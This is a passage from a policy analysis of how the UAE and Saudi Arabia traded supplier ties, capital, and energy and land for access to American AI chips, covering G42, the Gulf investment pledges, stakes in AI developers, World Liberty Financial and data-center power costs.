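| Microsoft | $1.5 billion and access to its technology | A minority stake, a board seat, a large cloud customer |
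| US government | Political support for the deal, and restraint over penalties | Less Huawei equipment in the Gulf, and an American company inside G42 |

G42 became a renter in the sense used in the previous section. Microsoft kept the chips in its own data center, and Raimondo stressed that the deal did not authorize any transfer of AI models or GPUs. This made the first phase fairly safe for the United States, because renting gave G42 no chips to ship elsewhere.

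Within weeks, however, congressional staff learned that the companies were already discussing a second phase, which could send advanced chips to G42 itself. Politico reported in *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024) that Microsoft and the Commerce Department had given Congress different accounts of who was behind the deal. According to a Republican staff member, the department called it purely commercial, while Microsoft called it Raimondo's idea. The staff member also feared that Raimondo had already promised G42 approval for future chips. A department employee denied this, and a spokesperson said that several departments would review any export decision.

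In July 2024 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the administration for a classified briefing. The public still did not know what G42 had promised BIS about its Chinese assets, what penalty it had avoided or how Microsoft would enforce the security terms.

### Buying access or escaping a penalty

Whether G42 gave up Chinese hardware to gain access to American technology or to avoid a penalty depends on what would have happened if it had refused. If the reports are right, refusing would have left it worse off than before the talks. A company on the Entity List cannot get controlled American goods or technology without a licence, and G42 was then building a $100 million supercomputer with Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker. It had also been buying from American companies before the November 2023 rule required it to ask permission for advanced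 chips. Some of what the US government later granted therefore restored access that G42 had before the rule.

G42 also had commercial reasons to change suppliers. Xiao said of Chinese AI companies that "they're not leaders in this domain", and the American chips were better. This explains why G42 would buy from Nvidia, but not why it would give up everyone else. In early 2023, while it was in talks with Microsoft, G42 was still adding Chinese investments. Left alone, it would probably have kept both sets of partners, as many companies do. The threat is the best explanation for why it agreed to give up the Chinese ones.

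If Raimondo made the alleged promise, G42 gave up its Chinese ties in exchange for future chips; otherwise, it did so to stay eligible for chips that BIS could still refuse. Later events fit the second account better. G42 waited 19 months after the Microsoft announcement for its own licence, and American customers in the UAE reportedly got theirs first. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* noted an earlier Wall Street Journal report that American officials wanted to cut off G42's direct access to chips.

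The 2023–2024 exchange is therefore best described as a concession G42 made to avoid a penalty. G42 also gained immediate access to rented computing and Microsoft's money, and a chance of owning chips later. It gave up less than it seems. It was presumably paid for the shares it sold, and Microsoft's $1.5 billion was about 15 times the estimated value of the ByteDance stake. The main drawbacks were that G42 had to replace its systems and lost Huawei as an alternative supplier.

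### How complete the break was

G42 made separate promises about its equipment and its investments, and there is better evidence that it kept the one about equipment. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, praised the Microsoft deal in June 2024 because it pushed out Huawei, as Lim reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (2024). The US government later licensed chips for G42 and then gave it standing status, which would have been surprising if G42 were still using Huawei servers. But these are judgements by officials who wanted the deal to work, and a published inspection of G42's data centers would be much stronger evidence.

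Even if G42 removed all its Chinese hardware, that would cover only one company. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes data centers and telecom networks built by Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies that still operate across the region, including in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Biden administration officials said in 2024 that the UAE was willing to replace its Huawei telecom equipment, but they did not report any actual replacement.

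The evidence for the sale of the Chinese investments looks weaker. In July 2024, five months after 42XFund claimed to have sold everything in China, Bloomberg (2024) reported that another Abu Dhabi investment company, Lunate, had taken over management of the fund. According to Bloomberg's sources, the fund held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the February sale may have been partly a transfer to a related owner, or the fund may have sold only some of its holdings.

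Lunate is also part of Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire. Bloomberg describes it as a unit of International Holding Company, the conglomerate he chairs, while The Circuit's *Lunate’s $105 billion in assets make it an overnight MENA powerhouse* places it under a different subsidiary. Under either account, Lunate falls within his Royal Group, which is also G42's parent. G42 may have kept its promise literally, since it no longer managed the fund, but the assets stayed within its chairman's businesses.

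How much the transfer to Lunate matters depends on why the US government wanted the shares sold. Gallagher objected that any investment in China funds the Communist Party, and on that view moving the stakes to Lunate achieved nothing. If the concern was that Chinese companies would get American chips, the transfer matters less, because a small shareholding in ByteDance gives ByteDance no access to G42's servers. The transfer also shows that an Emirati promise can bind one company and leave its sister companies free. The US government has not objected to every Emirati investment with a Chinese connection. In January 2026 MGX took 15 percent of TikTok's American business when ByteDance sold it under an American law.

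In July 2024 the two House chairmen alleged in a letter that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade American sanctions (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They also acknowledged that Microsoft would restrict sensitive technology during the first phase.

### The missile allegation

The most serious accusation against G42 concerns events before the break. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software for optimising the missiles' flight. Longer range would give Chinese pilots more time to target American aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

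The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources. Middle East Eye's summary adds that it was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and that the transfer may not have broken any law. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

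Some later accounts make the allegation sound worse. The American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* refers to reports that G42 had been transferring advanced American semiconductors to China, and that some of these chips had allegedly improved missiles. The summaries in *Middle East Eye* and *The Week* describe technology from G42, including software, and do not mention American chips.

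If the intelligence was accurate, it helps explain why the Biden administration pressed so hard in 2023. It does not show that G42 broke its later promise.

### The diversion objection and the reply

Critics of chip sales to the UAE worry about two forms of diversion, smuggling and remote use by Chinese companies. Gallagher raised both in his letter, warning that Huawei might get hardware and cloud computing through partners like G42. In *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, Mattone (2026) reported that critics of the July 2026 rule feared Beijing could end up renting the UAE's computing power.

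The American Security Project calls chip-smuggling networks widespread and doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can police the Gulf deals. BIS laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million from its budget. The Commerce Department asked Congress to raise that budget from $171 million to $303 million for 2026. The think tank also says the security and reporting requirements in the Gulf agreements remain unclear, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are adequate.

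The evidence against G42 itself is thinner. Neither Gallagher's letter nor *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by Senate Banking Democrats, describes a case of AI chips going from G42 to China. But G42 owned few advanced chips before its 2025 licence, so this clean record is weak evidence of how it will handle 35,000 or more.

G42 and its American supporters reply that they can monitor the chips. In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for the American semiconductors in its data centers. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the framework would use cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. As Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (2026), Helberg said American policymakers would have "total transparency" over G42's clusters.

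Cryptographic tracking usually relies on a secret key inside each chip, which lets software confirm that a particular chip is still there. This would help against smuggling. Without such tracking, inspectors would have to count chips by hand, because electricity use wouldn't reliably show that some were missing. Removing 1,000 chips from a site with 35,000 would cut its power demand by only about 3 percent, and ordinary changes in workload could hide that.

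Remote use is harder to detect because the chip never moves and a Chinese developer can rent it through a company registered elsewhere. Xiao acknowledged a version of this problem in November 2023, telling a Fortune conference that once data or models reach a client, "you don't have that type of control anymore" (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). Microsoft's right to audit G42 helps where G42 uses Microsoft's technology, but it may not cover a cluster of Nvidia chips that G42 owns and rents to others.

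Helberg's assurance also deserves some skepticism. He described the framework as voluntary, and G42 had announced only that it intended to build it. In the same testimony he praised the UAE as a major investor that had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee object that G42 would be helping to write the standards for its own purchases. They have a motive too, since their report accuses the Trump family of profiting from Emirati investments in the family's cryptocurrency company. But their objection holds regardless, and independent inspectors would address it better than G42's own framework.

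Supporters of the sales also argue that refusing them would be worse. Chhabra argued that the Microsoft deal would replace Huawei's equipment with American equipment, and American Security Project accepts that broad export controls gave up influence in the Gulf to China. This argument is strongest for the first phase, when G42 gave up Huawei equipment and got no chips. It is weaker for large sales of chips to G42, because China could not have supplied comparable chips in 2025.

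The July 2026 rule made G42's own checks more important, because BIS no longer reviews the company's conduct before each shipment. BIS can still end G42's standing status and now has the November rule on remote access, so Just Security overstates the change when it describes it as abandoning American oversight of technology transfers. But BIS will enforce the November rule with staff and money that American Security Project considers inadequate.

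## Capital as payment: investment pledges and stakes in AI companies

G42 gave up suppliers and Chinese shareholdings to stay in the American market. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have also offered money, in sums far larger than the value of what G42 gave up. The money takes four forms, which headlines tend to add together. Both governments have pledged to invest in the American economy at large. Gulf companies have paid for data centers in the United States. Gulf funds have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. An investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family.

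What the money can buy depends on who receives it. A pledge can please a president before anyone has spent a dollar. A data center in New York gives its owner chips that need no export licence. A share in an AI company entitles its owner to part of the profits and perhaps to the managers' attention, but the company cannot grant export licences. Money paid into a president's family business reaches someone who can give orders to BIS, the office that grants them.

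### What the pledges add up to

In March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington, the White House announced an Emirati pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years for AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) attributes the commitment to MGX and G42, while the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents it as the country's own. The embassy's version is more plausible, because two companies could hardly raise that much.

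The pledge would be hard to meet even for the country as a whole. Spread evenly, it comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output of roughly $550 billion. The UAE could reach that only by selling other assets, borrowing, relying on partners' money or being generous about what counts toward the total.

The embassy's wording would allow the $1.4 trillion to include more than new investment in the United States. It describes the money as committed to the UAE's "partnership with the United States", and under the same partnership it lists Emirati purchases of American chips for use in the Gulf. Those purchases are revenue for Nvidia, but they put no capital into the American economy. The embassy also gives no baseline for measuring new money. Emirati funds already owned large American portfolios in 2025, and a fund that sells an office block in Chicago to buy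 shares in a data-center company makes a new investment without bringing new money into the United States.

The embassy publishes no running total either, so the best check is to add up known deals. Since 2025 MGX has taken part in the $40 billion purchase of the American company Aligned Data Centers and a $20 billion funding round for xAI, both described by Powers. It also joined a $30 billion round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), three other companies supplied $110 billion of the OpenAI round, leaving $12 billion from all other investors. MGX did not pay for these deals alone, but even if it had covered the first three and the remaining $12 billion, it would have spent $102 billion. An even pace would have required about $230 billion by November 2026.

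The pledge covers more than AI, and other purchases would raise the total, perhaps by a lot. The AI deals alone are not enough to establish that the UAE is on schedule, but there is also no published schedule for judging whether it is late.

The Saudi pledge grew faster than the list of projects behind it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman offered $600 billion in January 2025. When Trump visited Riyadh that May, the deals the White House listed totalled less than half of that, including $142 billion in arms purchases. In November 2025 the crown prince raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion, close to a full year of Saudi economic output. Powers gives the figure as "up to" $1 trillion, wording that lets the kingdom honour the pledge with almost any amount.

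Pledges like these have still been useful to the countries that made them. Helberg cited the Emirati pledge when he defended G42's monitoring plans before Congress. The pledges also give American officials a domestic reason to approve chips for a foreign state, especially since the campus agreement of May 2025 ties Emirati spending at home to matching spending in the United States. An unspent pledge may be more useful to the UAE than a spent one, because the UAE can slow its investment if the chips stop coming. This threat works only while American officials expect the money to arrive.

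### Data centers on American soil

Gulf companies have spent much smaller sums on data centers in the United States, but the results are easier to verify. EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business publication, reports that Core42 is expanding its Lake Mariner site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and signed a lease for another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis in May 2026. In June, Core42 secured $550 million in financing from HSBC, a British bank.

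At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip used earlier for Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the 80 megawatts would run about 35,000 chips, the number in G42's 2025 export licence. Nvidia needs no export licence to deliver chips to New York, because they stay in the United States. Core42 can therefore roughly double its computing capacity by adding chips there, without asking BIS to approve another shipment.

Humain has the same option. Powers notes that, according to the trade press, some of the 600,000 Nvidia chips Humain hopes to buy will go to American sites run by its joint venture with Global AI, an infrastructure company. Comparing that number with Humain's export licence therefore overstates how far the licence falls short of its plans.

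A Gulf owner gives up control by keeping its chips at Lake Mariner in New York, where they are entirely under American law. The US government could restrict the owner's use of them without having to persuade anyone in Abu Dhabi. That may not matter to a Gulf state that wants Arabic models trained quickly, but the site would be of little use to one that wants computing it can rely on during a dispute with the United States.

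MGX invests on a larger scale, mostly alongside others. When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers, it named MGX as one of four initial equity funders. MGX's partners in buying Aligned include Nvidia, Microsoft, xAI and the asset manager BlackRock. The $40 billion for Aligned buys an existing company, and most of it goes to the previous owners. Powers reports that Aligned may issue as much as $50 billion in debt to expand. Equity from long-term owners like MGX helps a company borrow on that scale, so the Gulf contributes indirectly to new construction.

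### Shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024 as one of the main backers of a $6.6 billion round. It invested again in March 2026, in a $122 billion round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that MGX was one of five firms leading the last $10 billion or so, with at least three others also taking part. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record-breaking $122B funding round that brings its valuation to $852B* (2026), published a week later, overstates MGX's role by naming it among the investors that led the whole round with SoftBank. OpenAI (2026) described the $122 billion as "committed capital", so some of it had yet to arrive. The three largest investors accounted for all but $12 billion of the round. That remainder would buy 1.4 percent of OpenAI at the round's valuation, and MGX shared it with other investors,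 so its new stake must be smaller.

Emirati investment in Anthropic began in 2024, when the administrators of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its large block of Anthropic shares and a company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million worth, according to court filings. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, was a "significant investor" in a $13 billion round in September 2025. In February 2026, MGX co-led a $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion (Anthropic, 2026). TechBriefly's *Anthropic closes $30 billion Series G at $380 billion valuation* (2026) lists QIA among the other participants. MGX invested again in May, in a round co-led by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund (GIC, 2026). EnterpriseAM also lists vehicles linked to Sheikh Tahnoon's International Holding Company among the investors.

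MGX joined xAI's $6 billion round in December 2024 and, with QIA, its $20 billion round announced in January 2026. Humain said the following month that it had put $3 billion into xAI, the largest amount any Gulf investor has disclosed investing in one of these three companies. xAI then became part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, so the investors' stakes are now presumably SpaceX shares.

| Company | Gulf investor | Date | Known role or amount | Whole round | Source |
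|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | October 2024 | A main backer | $6.6 billion | Powers |
| OpenAI | MGX | March 2026 | One of five leaders of the last $10 billion | $122 billion | Bloomberg |
| Anthropic | Mubadala | 2024 | About $500 million | Sale by FTX | Court filings |
| Anthropic | QIA | September 2025 | Significant investor | $13 billion | Powers |
| Anthropic | MGX, QIA | February 2026 | MGX co-led, QIA took part | $30 billion | Anthropic, TechBriefly |
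| Anthropic | MGX | May 2026 | Significant investor | Includes $15 billion committed earlier | GIC |
| xAI | MGX | December 2024 | Took part | $6 billion | xAI |
| xAI | MGX, QIA, Humain | Early 2026 | Humain $3 billion, others unpublished | $20 billion | Powers, Humain |

The table leaves out money that reaches the companies through other funds. Powers reports that Sanabil, a subsidiary of the Saudi Public Investment Fund, has backed Coatue, Insight Partners and Founders Fund, all of which have invested in Anthropic. No Saudi fund is among Anthropic's known direct investors, but Saudi money may have bought Anthropic shares through these firms. Outsiders can't tell, because a venture firm keeps its clients' money in separate pools.

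Anthropic's filing for its share offering, made public on October 26, 2026, names no Gulf shareholder, according to EnterpriseAM, and mentions the region only in describing where the shares could be marketed. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains that the only significant holders Anthropic disclosed were Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, because owners of less than 5 percent can stay anonymous if they are not selling. At the offer price of $83 a share, 5 percent of Anthropic's issued shares was worth about $55 billion, so a Gulf investor that was not selling could own a stake worth nearly that much without being named.

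Reports on other investors suggest a smaller figure for MGX. Asianet Newsable puts GIC's total investment at over $4.5 billion and Coatue's at $4.75 billion. GIC and Coatue led the February round, and MGX and others ranked below them, so MGX probably invested no more than they did. A few billion dollars is a reasonable guess.

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 18 at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims (*Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). An investor who put in a few billion dollars at the February valuation had therefore roughly quadrupled that money at the offer price and quintupled it at the opening, before accounting for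 dilution from later share issues.

Ownership brings very little say over how Anthropic behaves. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the seven founders hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with five financially disinterested trustees can choose most of the board. The public gets Class A shares with one vote each, so a fund with 3 percent of those would have about 1.5 percent of the votes. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the value of those two companies' combined holdings at over $300 billion, but they hold non-voting shares. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board, and Musk controls SpaceX.

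These investments do not give shareholders access to model weights or priority access to computing capacity. Powers observes that two decades of Gulf investment in Silicon Valley had few economic effects at home and transferred little technology. The data centers came when the Gulf states began to negotiate for chips.

Gulf shareholdings in AI companies also match poorly with which companies build in the Gulf. OpenAI has an Emirati shareholder and a large project in Abu Dhabi, which looks like an exchange. But Microsoft, one of the biggest American operators in the UAE, instead invested in G42. Anthropic has sold shares to Emirati and Qatari investors but has not built in the Gulf, and it is not among the eight American companies that BIS approved in July 2026 to receive chips in the UAE without individual licences. Selling shares may have made some deals easier, but companies have also built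 in the Gulf without doing so.

### Amodei's memo

In 2024, Anthropic reportedly refused to let Saudi investors buy FTX's stake in the company, citing national security. But in July 2025, WIRED published an internal memo in which chief executive Dario Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

Amodei wrote that the investment would probably enrich dictators and that he was not happy about it. He argued for taking it mainly on competitive grounds. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money while rivals took it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. He distinguished purely financial investment from large data centers in the Gulf, which he still opposed because they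 would give authoritarian governments part of the AI supply chain.

Critics of Amodei could cite his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. As he conceded in the memo, an investor that expects to be asked to fund the next round has some influence over a company even without votes. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making other concessions, and to hold firm if investors asked for more. That plan depends on the resolve of a company that had just changed its mind about taking Gulf money. If each developer takes Gulf capital because the others do, the Gulf states can also bargain with all of them, and no developer gains an advantage.

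So far Anthropic appears to have kept to Amodei's distinction, at least judging by which companies have approval to put chips in the UAE. His argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money now looks weaker. In November 2026 alone, the company arranged to raise about $107 billion, more than the total he had attributed to the Gulf. He could not have known this in July 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at a small fraction of its later price, and early Gulf money may have helped it reach that price. But Anthropic could now refuse Gulf money with much less harm to itself, so the memo is a weak justification for taking more.

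### How much the capital matters

The sums the Gulf has offered look enormous until one sets them beside what American companies are spending.

| Item | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati pledge, averaged per year | $140 billion | 2025–2035 |
| Capital spending expected from the largest US technology companies | Over $800 billion | 2026 |
| OpenAI's round: Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank | $110 billion | March 2026 |
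| OpenAI's round: all other investors, including MGX | $12 billion | March 2026 |
| Anthropic's public offering and private placement | $107 billion | November 2026 |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | Nearly $900 billion | Over several years |

On these numbers, Gulf money is marginal. If the UAE invested its full $140 billion every year and put all of it into AI, it would add about a sixth to the $800 billion that Powers expects the large technology companies to spend in 2026. The actual amounts are far smaller. Powers reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been pressing Gulf funds for $50 billion or more since early 2026. If that money was for the March round, the Gulf supplied at most a quarter of what he sought, and the round still closed.

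Anthropic's offering is stronger evidence still, because it shows who provides the money when a leading developer needs a large sum at once. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round* lists seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale, none of them from the Gulf. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* puts Google and Nvidia at $10 billion each. Gulf funds may have bought shares in the public sale, where buyers' names are not published, but demand there was several times the number of shares on offer, so Anthropic would hardly have needed their money. It also had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

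The opposing argument is that Gulf money mattered more when funding rounds were smaller. OpenAI's October 2024 round was $6.6 billion, about a twentieth of the round it closed 17 months later, so a billion dollars from Abu Dhabi would have been a large part of it. American officials treated the money as important then. Powers writes that the White House arranged meetings in June 2023 between Sheikh Tahnoon and executives of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, that Commerce Secretary Raimondo introduced Altman to Gulf leaders, and that Gulf funding for American AI companies rose fivefold in 2024.

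The $800 billion is also a partly misleading comparison because most of it pays for the technology companies' own data centers, which a developer can use only by renting capacity from its competitors. Lichtenberg points out that Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell rival AI. Money that suppliers invest in developers tends to return to them as orders. Some of it is also less firm than it looks, since $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technical milestone, and Google's purchase of Anthropic shares partly fulfils an earlier commitment. A sovereign fund that does not sell cloud services is a more independent investor, which would matter to a developer trying not to depend on its suppliers.

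Gulf money would also matter more if other investors pulled back. Shares in AI infrastructure companies fell in the weeks before Anthropic's offering, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its computing suppliers rely on outside financing. Without it, they might deliver capacity late or not at all. Funds controlled by a few officials can keep buying when banks and pension managers stop. Powers cites a Saudi prince's support for Citicorp in 1991 and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority's aid to Citigroup during the global financial crisis. But much of the Gulf's income comes from oil, and a general slump could reduce that income just as other investors pull back.

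The embassy quotes Brett McGurk, a former White House official, saying that he doesn't know "how you win the AI race" without partners who have massive capital and energy. McGurk works for Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE. He groups capital with energy, but capital is less scarce, and evidence from 2026 indicates that leading developers can find it in many places. Gulf investment was probably important to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and is still useful to them, but capital now gives the UAE and Saudi Arabia less bargaining power than it did when they started.

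Powers thinks Gulf rulers invest in AI, the industry at the center of the American economy, mainly to secure American protection rather than chips, much as they have put oil income into American banks and government debt since the 1970s. He calls these AI investments "AI investment qua protection money". That would explain why the rulers keep investing even where a stake brings no technology. If he is right, the investments have bought poor protection, since Iran struck data centers in the Gulf during the 2026 war.

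### World Liberty Financial

The best-documented payment to a politician's private business bought a stake in World Liberty Financial, a company run by the families of Trump and of Steve Witkoff, now a presidential envoy. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of the company. The Wall Street Journal revealed the sale about a year later, after BIS had licensed chips for G42.

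Trump reported $263 million from the sale in his financial disclosure for 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article of July 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that his companies received a total of nearly $800 million from World Liberty in 2025, shared with family members.

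A second transaction helped World Liberty less directly. In spring 2025 MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a digital token that World Liberty issues and promises to redeem for a dollar. Binance received the money, although Powers writes that it went into World Liberty itself. World Liberty gains because the issuer of such a token normally invests the dollars behind it in short-term government debt and keeps the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion invested for a year would earn about $80 million.

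World Liberty and the White House deny any connection with chips. World Liberty spokesman David Wachsman said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the January transaction and called claims of a link to chip policy "100% false". At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. His answer bears on the allegation but does not rule it out, because a president who wanted to reward an investor could act through White House staff without any such conversation.

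There are some good alternative explanations for the chip decisions. Trump dropped the AI Diffusion Rule for every country, and his administration wanted American chips to spread. In November 2025 Humain received permission for the same number of chips as G42, although no Saudi investor is known to have bought a stake in World Liberty, so such a payment wasn't necessary to win that licence. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund had earlier put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law.

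The July 2026 rule set the UAE apart, and the Journal's sources attribute it to the war with Iran. The UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Emirati officials then asked the White House for better treatment, citing India, whose trade benefits improved after it became a Major Defense Partner in 2016. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, says the UAE holds the same defense status and hosts an American export control officer. Gulf officials had also been seeking chips since the Biden administration, long before the investment. But the war explanation is equally consistent with a reward for military help and a favour to a business partner, because either would have needed a respectable public reason. The officials who cite the war also have an interest in doing so.

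The record establishes a conflict of interest. A foreign government's national security adviser paid a large sum into the president's family business, the president received more than half of it, and his administration later made decisions worth billions of dollars to companies the adviser controls. No published document or testimony shows that the payment changed any of those decisions. The timing cannot settle whether it did, since the UAE would have wanted the chips and the administration would have had reasons to sell them even without the payment.

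More evidence may come out through the courts and Congress. On October 22, 2026, a shareholder in Circle, which issues a competing token, sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf. He alleges that the $500 million stake and the Binance transaction violated the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars officeholders from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Circle said it had not authorised the suit. In a separate case brought by the cryptocurrency investor Justin Sun, World Liberty filed a list of its owners in August to argue that the federal court lacked jurisdiction. *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, reports that the list traces two of the owners to the UAE but gives no percentages.

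WLFireside also reported that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. They had said they would investigate the investment if they won. On November 25 Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia called World Liberty a "Trump family crypto scam" and said that subpoenas and depositions could reveal more about the agreement. Democrats will not control the committees until the new Congress meets in January 2027. They will then be able to demand records and question officials, but they cannot order BIS to change a licence.

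Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute, told EnterpriseAM that he found a complete reversal of AI cooperation hard to imagine because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. An investigation could still matter, because G42's standing status is due to lapse in April 2027 and the administration would have to decide whether to extend it just as the committees begin asking for documents.

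## Energy and land as payment: power, sites and their exposure to attack

By late 2026 the leading AI developers could raise money in many places but still struggled to find enough electricity for their chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia offer power, open desert and quick permission to build. That power can't be sent to California, so developers who want to use it have to put their chips in the Gulf, where Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centers in March 2026.

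### What the Gulf can supply

In *From Crude to Compute*, Soliman (2025) argues that energy is the Gulf's main advantage in AI. The region's six monarchies hold 21.4 percent of the world's natural gas reserves and generated about 756 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. (A constant one-gigawatt load uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year.) Soliman has an interest in the subject, since the policy arm of a venture capital firm supported his report and he advises clients at a consulting company.

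Gas produces most of the UAE's electricity today. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) puts gas at 68.3 percent of the total and nuclear at 22.9 percent. The nuclear power comes from the four reactors at Barakah, which have a combined capacity of just over 5.3 gigawatts.

The UAE's announced plan was to power its Abu Dhabi campus with nuclear, solar and gas. At its full 5 gigawatts, the campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the Barakah nuclear plant produces if its reactors run 90 percent of the time. That is about a quarter of the electricity the UAE now generates, so the country would have to build new plants or take power from existing customers.

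New solar farms would supply much less power than their headline capacity. Soliman cites a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that the Gulf will add 40 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2028, and calls this more power than the UAE generated in 2024. But a solar panel in the desert averages about a quarter of its maximum output over a full day. Forty gigawatts of panels would therefore average about 10 gigawatts, roughly half of what the UAE generates. A 5-gigawatt campus running on solar alone would use half of that output and need batteries every night.

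The Gulf states have the fuel and the land, and they can also coordinate power and data center construction. In Abu Dhabi the government owns the utilities, allocates the land and controls the fund that can pay for construction, so it can plan a power plant and a data center as one project, without a local vote. Nuclear power is still slow to build. Construction at Barakah began in 2012, and the fourth reactor entered commercial service in 2024. Gas plants and solar farms take much less time.

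An American developer has to deal with a separate utility, a grid operator, and state and local authorities. In busy regions, connecting a very large customer can take years because the utility has to study the request and build new lines. New power plants also face delays, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years to go from requesting a connection to operating commercially.

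On paper the Gulf is much faster, with the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE due within 19 months of its announcement. So far, though, the region has little capacity in operation. EnterpriseAM, citing the property company JLL, reports that the whole Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data-center capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning. Colossus 2, a single American site, has nearly as much as the region has in operation. The comparison is a little unfair to the Gulf, which spent much of this period waiting for chip licences and part of it at war.

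### Price or speed

A worked example helps separate the value of cheap power from the value of getting it early. Large data centers negotiate their electricity contracts privately, so the prices here are assumptions: 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Gulf, which is deliberately low, and 8 cents in the United States, close to what American industry pays on average. A third column shows an American developer paying 12 cents for power it can get quickly, such as from gas turbines on its own site.

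A 1-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, it holds about 435,000 chips. If each costs $60,000, including its share of the servers and networking, the chips cost about $26 billion. That fits the estimate of close to $40 billion for a complete site, which leaves about $14 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment. Spread over five years, the cost of the chips is $5.2 billion a year.

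| | Gulf, 4 cents | US, 8 cents | US, 12 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly electricity bill | $350 million | $700 million | $1,050 million |
| Yearly cost of chips | $5.2 billion | $5.2 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Electricity as a share of chip cost | 7% | 13% | 20% |

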